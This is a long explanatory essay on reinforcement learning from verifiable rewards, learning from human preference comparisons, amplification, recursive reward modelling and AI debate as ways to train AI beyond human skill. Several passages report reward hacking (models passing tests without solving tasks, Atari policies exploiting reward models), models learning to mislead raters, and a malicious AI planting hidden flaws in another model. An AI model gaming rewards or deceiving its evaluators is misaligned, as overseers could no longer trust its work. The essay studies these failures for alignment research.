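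An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* had raised the same issue. RL made the model's most common answer right more often, but it did not improve the chance that at least one of many attempts would be right. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten can look far more capable after RL raises that to nine out of ten, even if it can't solve any problem that was beyond it before. This test used a small model and a learned reward model, so it doesn't settle what larger runs can do. The idea persists in Verma's (2026) *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which has a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". If that is right in general, RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it learned from human text, and the kind of discovery that Silver and Sutton admire in AlphaZero would take something more.

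### Proofs

Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. A program that only compares final answers will accept a right number reached through bad reasoning.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a program can check step by step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as inspired by AlphaZero. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from around 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by trying steps and checking them in Lean. Lean is closer to the rules of Go than a test suite is, because an argument that only sounds convincing gets no reward. People still have to check that the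 statement in Lean means the same as the original problem.

Two weeks before Karpathy's post, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. The result showed that RL could work on problems much harder to solve than to check. This doesn't contradict Karpathy, who was writing about open domains. Nature Asia (2025) notes that AlphaProof remained limited on other kinds of difficult problems.

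### Outcomes that come late or not at all

Mathematics suits RLVR because a program can mark an answer in moments. Guo and colleagues made little use of RL on software engineering tasks because the tests took so long to run, and R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on one benchmark of such tasks, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's earlier chatbot. They proposed to keep training while the tests run. That may work when results take an hour, but not when they take ten years, as they would for a railway that takes that long to build.

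Silver and Sutton accept that learning from the physical world will be slow, and give drug trials as an example. They see a safety benefit in this, because it may limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. To speed up learning, they suggest simulators, world models and measurements that arrive early. A patient's resting heart rate is available every morning, while it may take decades to find out whether the assistant's advice prevented a heart attack. But heart rate is only a proxy for health, and the assistant may find ways to lower it that do the patient no good.

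Other outcomes cannot be measured with an instrument. Silver and Sutton could reply that the outcome of a joke is the audience's laughter. That reply works when the people affected can tell how things turned out. But a customer who gets bad pension advice may be satisfied for twenty years, during which a reward based on satisfaction is no better than a rating made on the day the advice was given.

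### Choosing what to measure

Silver and Sutton say that the world is full of possible rewards, and list profit, exam results, energy consumption and "likes" among many others. But some of these are flawed measures. A "like" is grounded in their sense, since it comes after somebody has seen the post, but it also expresses approval and so has many of the faults they find in ratings. An AI tutor can raise exam results by teaching more Spanish or by drilling its pupil in exam technique. Checkable rewards have the same problem. Language models, for example, have learned to pass software tests without solving the task.

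The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton never explain which observations their reward network should count, which should take priority when two conflict, or how later evidence should change what the system has already learned. Saying that the reward will adapt does not explain how it would stay close to what the user wants.

Silver and Sutton reply that people manage this with one another. An employer who notices staff gaming a target changes it. They argue that the reward of a system told to make paperclips could likewise be changed at the first signs of human concern, long before the system used up the Earth's resources, although they admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The AI researcher Steven Byrnes responds that their proposal leaves the central problem unsolved.

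Their proposal also brings back human feedback at the upper level, where the user's satisfaction corrects the reward. The ceiling they describe for ratings applies there too, because users can't correct a harm they don't notice. The user has an easier job than a rater, because the user judges how they feel after a month of following the advice, while a rater has to predict this from reading it. This helps with fitness advice, but much less with network security, where a successful break-in may leave no trace the user can see.

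### Karpathy's later doubts

Karpathy has since become sceptical of RL itself. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning" for LLM training* reports that he considers reward functions unreliable and easy to game, and doubts that they are a good way to teach intellectual problem solving. He argues that people learn by much more efficient methods that nobody has yet properly invented for machines.

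Karpathy still thinks that RL improves on imitation and expects its use to keep growing. He is not arguing for a return to human ratings. R1-Zero shows part of the inefficiency. By the end of training, it could write up to 65,536 tokens in one answer, and the only feedback was whether the final result was right. It had no search like AlphaZero's to make up for this.

A developer could instead reward each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* tried this and got better results than from rewarding only the whole answer. But the step scores came from a learned reward model, and Guo and colleagues later avoided such models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored steps or whole answers, because the policy could exploit them. For reasoning in ordinary language, developers therefore have to choose between frequent feedback from a proxy and a single, more reliable check at the end. Formal proof partly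 avoids this trade-off because Lean can reject a faulty step immediately, though it can't determine whether a valid step helps complete the proof.

Karpathy has suggested two ways forward. A model could write down lessons from experience and consult them later, without changing its parameters. Models could also train in interactive environments, where they act and see the consequences, much as Silver and Sutton propose. For the second, he thinks the main difficulty is building enough environments, with enough variety and quality. Someone also has to define success in each environment, which is still hard to program for tasks on Karpathy's original list, such as writing a good summary or a good joke.

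## The view that people can teach what they can recognise but not do

Most people who laugh at a good joke could not have written it. If judging is easier than doing, a system that learns from people's judgements could become better at a task than the people who trained it, even without the objective score that Karpathy asks for. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aims to use human judgements to train systems on tasks where people can "recognize the desired behavior, but not necessarily demonstrate it". One of its examples is a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours. Anyone can see when the robot falls over, but nobody could steer it well enough to show it how to walk, so it could not learn by imitation.

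When a rater only judges which of two attempts is better, the policy has to find improvements through trial and error, so it may acquire a skill that nobody demonstrated. On this view, the policy can improve only as long as the rater can tell which attempt is better, regardless of the rater's own skill at the task.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, later argued that most kinds of work are easier to evaluate than to do. His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which he wrote while at OpenAI, gives everyday examples. In sport, spectators must be able to tell who is ahead, or nobody would watch, yet playing must be hard enough for the best players to stand out. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and companies review their employees' work in a fraction of the time the work took. Leike wants AI systems to do research on AI safety while people concentrate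 on evaluating the results.

### From comparisons to a reward

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare two attempts because their comparisons were more consistent than their scores for individual attempts. People compared pairs of short video clips while the reward model and the policy were still training. They could choose a clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell", and the researchers left "can't tell" pairs out of the data.

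The reward model gives a number to every step in a clip. Adding these up gives the clip's total, $R_1$ for the first clip and $R_2$ for the second. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the totals into a probability that the person will prefer the first clip:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

As with Elo ratings, only the difference between the two clips' rewards matters. A clip one point ahead has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a clip two points ahead has an 88% chance. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

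Training adjusts the reward model to make its predictions fit people's choices. It does so by reducing the *cross-entropy loss*, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the person made:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

The sum runs over all compared pairs. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. If they chose the second, the values are reversed, and for a tie both are 0.5.

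Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total of 1.5 and another a total of 0.5, so that it predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the first clip, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the second. Training changes the difference between the totals in proportion to the prediction error, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the unexpected choice changes the reward model almost three times as much as the expected one.

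The person judges a whole clip, but RL needs a reward for each step. The reward model can learn these rewards from thousands of compared pairs. If people usually prefer clips in which one car overtakes another, the model will give higher rewards to images of overtaking.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$. When someone picks a clip that is six points behind, this adjustment reduces the loss from 6.0 to 3.0, so a single slip has less influence on the reward model.

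### Seven Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games but hid the score from the policy. They blacked out the part of the screen that displays it and removed the signals that a life or a game had ended. Contractors played each game for five minutes to learn what it was about. They then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per pair. Their instructions were to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it.

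The contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each game, and the clips they compared covered at most about half a per cent of the policy's 50 million steps of play. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one run would cost about $25.

They ran the same experiment with a simulated rater, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. Its results are therefore evidence of how much a policy can learn from correct comparisons, not of how well people judge. On BeamRider and Pong, policies trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons matched or came close to those trained by RL on the true score. On Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually reached about the same level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved but did not catch up.

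Comparisons by real people usually worked as well as the same number of simulated comparisons, or slightly worse. Each game had only one run with real people, so small differences mean little, but two games showed larger ones.

In Enduro, a racing game, a policy that tries actions at random rarely overtakes another car. The RL algorithm therefore struggled to learn from the true score, and it did no better with simulated comparisons. But the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from before it could pass a car. It ended up playing better than a policy trained by the same algorithm on the true score. A different algorithm, DQN, got comparable results from the true score, so the contractors made up for a weakness in one algorithm and did not need to know anything about racing beyond what the score measures.

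In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to evaluate. The simulated rater avoided this problem because its ratings were based on the points earned in each clip.

In the best-known result, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no score, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. They didn't know how to write a reward function for a backflip, and none of them could have shown the robot which forces to apply at its joints. In another experiment, about 1,300 comparisons taught a policy to drive level with the other cars in Enduro instead of overtaking them, although changes in the background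 disrupted its driving.

In most of these tasks a rater can see within two seconds whether something good has happened, such as the robot landing on its feet. Silver and Sutton would probably accept many of these judgements as grounded, because the rater makes them after seeing the action's effects. The raters in Karpathy's imaginary Go program instead compare positions whose value depends on what happens a hundred moves later. The backflip shows that people can teach a physical skill they lack, but it is weak evidence that they can teach a strategy they don't understand.

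### Beating a human player without the score

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations by an expert game tester. Their policy first learned to imitate the tester and then improved through RL on a reward model. They used nine games and up to 6,800 comparisons per run. A simulated rater with access to the score made most of the comparisons.

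The table compares the tester's average with the results of two kinds of policy. Both first learned from the demonstrations, then one learned from simulated comparisons and the other from the true score.

| Game | Tester's average | Demonstrations and simulated comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
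| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play on Pong and Enduro, but "superhuman" means something much weaker here than it did for AlphaZero. In Pong, the tester lost to the built-in opponent by eight points on average and never did better than a draw, so a policy could beat the tester's score without playing remarkably well. The Breakout score also beats the tester's average, but results in that game varied widely depending on whether the policy learned to tunnel behind the wall.

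Enduro also shows how demonstrations can hold a policy back. With simulated comparisons and no demonstrations, the policy scored 1,600, compared with 1,200 after imitating a tester who averaged 641. But without demonstrations, the policy made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points. A rater can't reward a success that the policy never produces, even if the rater would easily recognise it.

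Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors make the comparisons in the version with demonstrations. Enduro was the only game in which the policies were superhuman under every condition, including this one. On Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors' comparisons led to clearly worse play than the simulated ones. The claim that human judgement alone can take a policy past human play in these games therefore rests mainly on Enduro.

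Comparisons also leave out how much better one clip is than the other. A rater gives the same answer whether the scores are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100. In Seaquest, where a submarine can shoot enemies or rescue divers, the comparisons did not capture how much more a completed rescue was worth. The policy never learned to bring the divers to the surface, partly for this reason and partly because another change to the game reduced the penalty for running out of air.

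### What happens when the comparisons stop

In both studies, people or the simulated rater normally kept comparing new clips as the policy improved. To test what this contributed, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from their best run in each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose during training while the true score fell sharply. Human mistakes cannot have caused this, because the frozen reward models came from runs with the simulated rater, the only ones repeated enough to choose a best run.

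The reward models agreed fairly well with the true score over 1,000 steps but less well over 25. Ibarz and colleagues think the policy could exploit slightly mistimed rewards. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Their policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

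These are small examples of what Karpathy predicted for his Go program. He also expected that collecting new comparisons would not solve the problem, but the Atari results are more encouraging. When comparisons continued during training, the policy's tricks appeared in new clips, the rater marked them down, and the reward model learned to give them lower scores. Ibarz and colleagues found no persistent reward hacking under these conditions. The correction works only if the rater can recognise the tricks, which is less certain when the policy is a language model that can learn to mislead its raters.

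### Random errors and shared errors

The contractors in the second study mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors to the simulated rater's labels at similar rates, performance fell little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Some of the contractors' other judgements did more damage because they were consistently biased. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy could then gain reward by missing the ball, because it got an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive.

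An invented example shows why the two kinds of error differ so much. Suppose one answer is slightly better than another and each rater independently has a 60% chance of noticing. With 101 raters, the chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

Suppose the worse answer has a flaw that the raters can't see and a confident style that they like, so it seems 2 points better to all of them. By the Bradley–Terry formula, each rater prefers the worse answer with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 88%.

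| Independent votes | Majority is right when each vote is 60% accurate | Majority is right when the flawed answer seems 2 points better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12% |
| 11 | 75% | Less than 0.1% |
| 101 | 98% | Practically never |

A reward model fitted to many such votes with a 60–40 split scores the better answer log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. This advantage is small but in the right direction, and RL can use it to improve the policy. Fitted to the 88–12 split, the reward model scores the flawed answer 2 points higher. More votes only make that estimate more precise, and RL then trains the policy to produce more answers with the same flaw.

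Developers can't detect shared errors by checking whether raters agree. In the example, two raters with the shared error choose the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 52% for two raters who make only random errors, so the group that is usually wrong looks much more reliable. Raters with different knowledge would help, but only as long as at least one of them can see the flaw, as when a doctor spots a mistake that every layperson misses.

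The same problem weakens Leike's evidence from peer review. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means that each committee rejected almost half of the papers the other accepted. The reviewers seem to recognise something about quality, but their agreement can't show whether they make the same mistakes. Leike claims only that judging a paper is easier than writing one that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves aside whether such papers advance science.

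### Work that is as hard to check as to do

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano claims that checking is much easier than doing in almost every field of research and development. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, says he thinks disagreement about this is the main difference between his views and Christiano's.

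In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do and tasks that are not. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and following somebody else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

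Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests, can make checking easier. But nobody can write an answer key for a question whose answer is unknown.

Even some work that seems easy to check takes expertise to check fully. Wei says that a layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, although building it took a team of engineers years. The layperson can see that photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, and may not think to ask. Much of an expert's skill lies in knowing what to look for, and a rater without that skill can miss the same flaws in every answer. Checking can also be easier than doing but still too hard for most people, as with reviewing the design of a nuclear reactor.

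Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that the encrypted file contains one. He also warns that work may be much harder to check when its author is trying to hide something. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of this technique would miss it. If a program is too dangerous to run before it is checked, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

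Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that people can usually judge a chatbot's answers today but eventually won't be able to, so he doesn't expect unaided ratings to be enough forever. He hopes to use another gap, which is that confirming a mistake is easier than finding it. A reviewer who would never find a bug in a long program may see it at once when somebody points to the line.

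Leike and his colleagues at OpenAI tested this by asking people to judge whether code was correct without running it or writing tests. Those who had comments from a model trained to find bugs did better on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger model would produce a clearer effect.

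## The view that AI help can extend human judgement: amplification

Amplification is a more ambitious use of AI help than having a model point out bugs in a program. A person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of an AI system, and the system learns to produce the combined answer by itself. The person then uses the improved copies to answer harder questions. Paul Christiano's October 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* takes AlphaGo Zero as a model for this process.

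### A person in place of the search

In AlphaGo Zero, a tree search improves on the network's moves, the network learns to copy the search, and the cycle repeats. Christiano pointed out that the improvement step could use other methods. A question-answering system could break a question into pieces and answer each one separately, or it could think for longer.

He hoped this would avoid the need for a reward function that captures what people care about. Outside Go, tree search would still need one, since it pursues a fixed objective. Longer thinking might be safer, because if a system is already *aligned*, meaning that it is trying to do what people want, more thought could make it more capable without changing what it is trying to do.

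In the version that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018, a human expert coordinates the copies. To compare two transit systems, the expert might ask one copy to estimate the costs and another to find the passengers each design serves badly, and then weigh the answers. The method assumes that an expert with several copies does better than one copy alone, but even a 10% advantage gives the system something to learn. The system also has to learn what counts as a good answer, which is defined only by how the expert combines the parts.

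### One question through two cycles

The 2018 paper calls the expert H and the system X. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers questions with X's help. For each question, H asks a series of subquestions, X answers them, and H gives a final answer. The computer records all of H's decisions.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers.
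3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give the answers from the third process directly, without any subquestions.

H′ saves the expert's time because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve the whole task.

One of the paper's test tasks can be pictured as a row of numbered boxes, each containing a slip of paper with the number of a box. No two slips have the same number. The task is to work out where you end up if you start at a given box and follow the slips for a given number of steps. H can look inside a box, and splits longer journeys in half. Suppose the slips lead from box 1 to 4, then to 7, 2 and 5, and the question is where four steps from box 1 lead.

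In the first cycle, X answers at random, so when H asks it where two steps from box 1 lead, H gets a meaningless number and answers the four-step question wrong. But H can answer two-step questions without help. H looks in box 1 and finds 4, then looks in box 4 and finds 7. X learns to answer two-step questions itself from many answers like this.

In the second cycle, H asks X the same subquestion and gets 7. It then asks where two steps from box 7 lead, gets 5, and gives the correct answer. X now learns to answer four-step questions directly. Each further cycle doubles the length of journey that X can manage, and the fifth covers the longest in the experiment, 63 steps. (In practice the cycles overlap, because all four processes run continuously.)

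Mistakes multiply in the same way. If X were right on 95% of two-step questions, H's four-step answers would be right only about 90% of the time, because each needs two correct subanswers. A 32-step journey contains 16 two-step pieces, so accuracy would fall to about 44% even if X copied every longer answer perfectly. Training therefore has to keep improving the short answers that longer ones depend on. Christiano and colleagues chose their mix of questions so that every likely subquestion came up often enough.

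### Five puzzles and a hand-written expert

The other four tasks were similar, such as finding the distance between two points in a network or working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables. In all five, a hand-written program took the place of H.

X learned the tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. X also needed far less supervision. The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers.

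These results show that the loop can be stable without an outside reward, but not that people can split up real questions or that a model could learn to imitate the less tidy way people would do it. The training questions also have to cover all the subquestions that may come up. That was easy for the puzzles, but nobody could list in advance everything an expert might ask about a transit system.

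### No winner at the end

A simulated game of Go ends with a winner even if both players choose their moves at random. AlphaGo Zero played terribly in its first games, but the network could learn from them because the rules still determined the winner correctly. In amplification, an expert who combines several bad answers usually produces another bad answer, and no rule marks it as wrong. For example, if every copy of the system underestimates construction delays, an expert who relies on the copies will probably do so too, and the next version of the system will learn the same mistake.

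A commenter on Christiano's essay asked whether amplification is also grounded, since at the bottom of the tree a person answers without help. That puts some correct answers into the training data, as when H looks inside a box, but it doesn't provide a result for each attempt the way a finished game does. Christiano granted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments.

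Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related problem in a critique that MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, published with Christiano's replies. He imagined a network that plays Go and finds somewhat better moves when it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to approximate the state the first reaches after 100 steps. The first network then runs for another 200 steps from that approximation, and the second learns to approximate the result. If the first network would have stopped improving at some point, this procedure will stop improving too, because it never uses game results to check whether play is getting better.

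Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not see this as a strong objection because he expects that people will eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each has little time. The disagreement is about whether human reasoning keeps improving when many people each do a short piece of it, or levels off like the network in Yudkowsky's example.

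AlexMennen (2018) points out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people usually judge a Go program only by how often it wins. That measure combines the program's skill with what it is trying to do, and the difference between them matters outside Go. A program may lose because it is trying to win but is weak, or because it is extremely good at steering the game towards positions that have nothing to do with winning, as it might if it combined a powerful search with an arbitrary rating of positions.

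AlphaGo Zero is a little like the second program when it steers towards a position that its network overrates, but searching beyond that position exposes the mistake, and training corrects it. On this account, the search makes the program more skilful and better aimed at winning, and the network loses some of each gain because it copies the search imperfectly. The cycle works because the search adds more than the copying loses. Amplification would need the same balance, so copying may introduce faults as long as the next round of human oversight removes them. The expert would have to notice those faults without the game results that help to remove them in Go.

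### Using the help to judge

The system in the 2018 experiments copied the amplified answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which instead uses AI help to judge answers. The user first trains a system on a simple task with an ordinary reward model. That system then helps the user evaluate a second system on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

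Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so the user has assistants that summarise the plot, follow how the characters develop, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants by rating their work. The user then rates the novel with their help, and that rating becomes the reward for the system that wrote it.

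The method depends on evaluation being easier than doing, as Leike has argued it usually is. It lets the writer try things that neither the user nor the assistants would have thought of, which a system that copies their answers can't easily do. But RL also finds gaps in the evaluation. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, the writer isn't rewarded for writing one that does. Leike and colleagues suggest training another assistant to look for aspects the evaluation has left out.

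They leave open whether small mistakes by one system cause larger mistakes in the next. If training can keep the errors small, they think one could argue that the whole series is safe with an argument like mathematical induction, in which the first system is aligned and each aligned system helps to produce an aligned successor.

### Novels in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried combining the two methods on real text. Their team at OpenAI, managed by Leike and Christiano, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the books in the training data averaged over 100,000 words, so a program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then joined the summaries and summarised those, repeating this until only one summary was left.

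Wu and colleagues trained the model with RLHF. Raters judged each summary only against the text the model had been given at that step, which might itself consist of summaries, so they could supervise work on books they hadn't read. Wu and colleagues estimated that having people read the entire book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries also scored 5, but on average the human summaries were much better, and the model's often read like lists of events.

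Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries at any single step, because errors from every level ended up in the final text. Training on the higher levels didn't help much. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree.

Some of the errors came from splitting books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, where small hints of love or resentment run through a book. Each hint is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so a major theme can be lost even if every summary is accurate.

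The experiment tested only part of amplification. A program decided how to split the books, and the researchers did not train a model to summarise a whole book in one step. They therefore did not test whether a model could learn to do what the whole tree did and then be used to start a harder cycle.

### People with ten minutes or one step

Other researchers have tested splitting up tasks using only people, an approach called *factored cognition*. *Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment from late 2018 in which people took ten-minute turns writing code to solve mathematical problems. Each person passed the code and notes to somebody who had not seen the problem. The groups solved some of the problems but were less efficient than one person working alone.

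One participant remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. Turns went best when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Low efficiency wouldn't rule out amplification, which only needs a group to achieve more than one person could in ten minutes. One of the experimenters thought the experiment settled little about the larger question, because the difficulties might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

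Ought (2020), a non-profit that studied factored cognition, tested whether people could judge an argument without seeing all of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then rated a single step, such as whether the quotations supported one of the smaller claims, and the main claim passed only if every step passed.

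Judges who saw only the main claim could do no better than guess. With the full argument, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. That figure overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data. Three other settings gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The results also didn't show whether arguments with smaller claims worked better than quotations alone, although amplification depends on larger trees doing better than small ones.

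Meaning that was spread across a text caused trouble here too. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the expert supported it by quoting the reviewer's words "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review suggests the activists are in their twenties, but no short quotation was enough to show this. Ought thought larger trees and written rebuttals would help with such cases. Rebuttals seem likely to help, because someone who has read the whole review could explain the mistake.

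More recent experiments have repeated parts of the training loop with newer language models. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), a model attempts planning problems, a program selects the correct solutions, and the next generation of the model trains on these and earlier correct solutions. Later generations solve more problems and find much longer plans than the original model. But the program can check whether a plan is correct, just as the rules of Go determine who won a game, so the improvement is little evidence of how a loop without such a check would perform.

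*RLPE* (2026) asked models to revise instructions they had written for other AI systems, after seeing how those instructions had worked. Nearly all the gains were below 3 percentage points. The models revised their instructions only once and did not split up the task, so this isn't a test of amplification, but the results suggest that a model may not improve its own output much by revising it.

### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

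Even if splitting works, the combined system may not have the same goals as its parts. Yudkowsky illustrates this in his critique with the philosopher John Searle's *Chinese room*, in which a man who speaks no Chinese produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room could understand it even though the man doesn't, and concludes that the man then couldn't use Chinese to order the food he likes.

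He fears that amplification would put its workers in the same position. Christiano had described a system of people who each work for one day and pass on messages, with nobody seeing the whole task. If they designed an AI system together using mathematics that none of them understood, their good intentions would not affect the design, because none of them could tell whether it was for good or evil. The book summaries show a harmless version of this, in which a rater can approve every step in the tree and never find out that the main theme has disappeared.

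Christiano replied that he had never assumed that aligned parts make an aligned whole. In his view, systems become misaligned because something in them optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak systems that don't do this, combine them in a way that doesn't introduce it, and repeat. He accepted that aligned workers could still carry out a harmful optimisation together, in which case "we're back to square one". He thought the disagreement was really about how far people can split up intellectual work, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks. The experiments with novels and film reviews are too small to settle it, but they show that splitting can lose information that no single worker would miss.

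Yudkowsky also objected to the copying step. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but training will produce imperfect copies. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly makes the computer's memory send mobile-phone signals. Testing whether it solves the cube will not reveal the signals. Likewise, a copy that passes as human could differ from a human in any way that people can't detect.

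Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect copies. His plan also needs an amplified overseer that can look into the weaker system's reasoning and find harmful side effects, and a way to identify the situations in which that system is likely to fail badly. He considered both problems hard, and said that if either proved impossible he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

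## The view that AI help can extend human judgement: debate

When AlphaZero recommends a move in Go, a novice cannot tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer the move, and the two copies can play on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes such a game as a debate about the first move, with the rules of Go as the judge. One game is good evidence of the move's quality only if both players are strong, because a weak opponent may fail to punish a bad move.

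Irving and colleagues want to train AI systems in the same way on questions that no rules can settle. Two copies of a system argue in front of a person, whose verdict replaces the score. They came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification, in which a person has to think of the right subquestions. In a debate, an opponent earns a reward for exposing the flaw in an answer.

### The debate game

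Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum. After training, users can take the system's first answer without running the debate.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The first debater loses if it has no answer. The judge could have felt sure and been wrong at each stage, so the debate continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

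A full comparison of holiday destinations would cover beaches, prices, the weather and every objection to every point, but a debate follows only one line of argument. That is enough if a debater can win by refuting a single statement. Each debater then has a reason to attack its opponent's weakest statement. Judges may find this rule unnatural, because people tend to forgive one false statement among several convincing ones.

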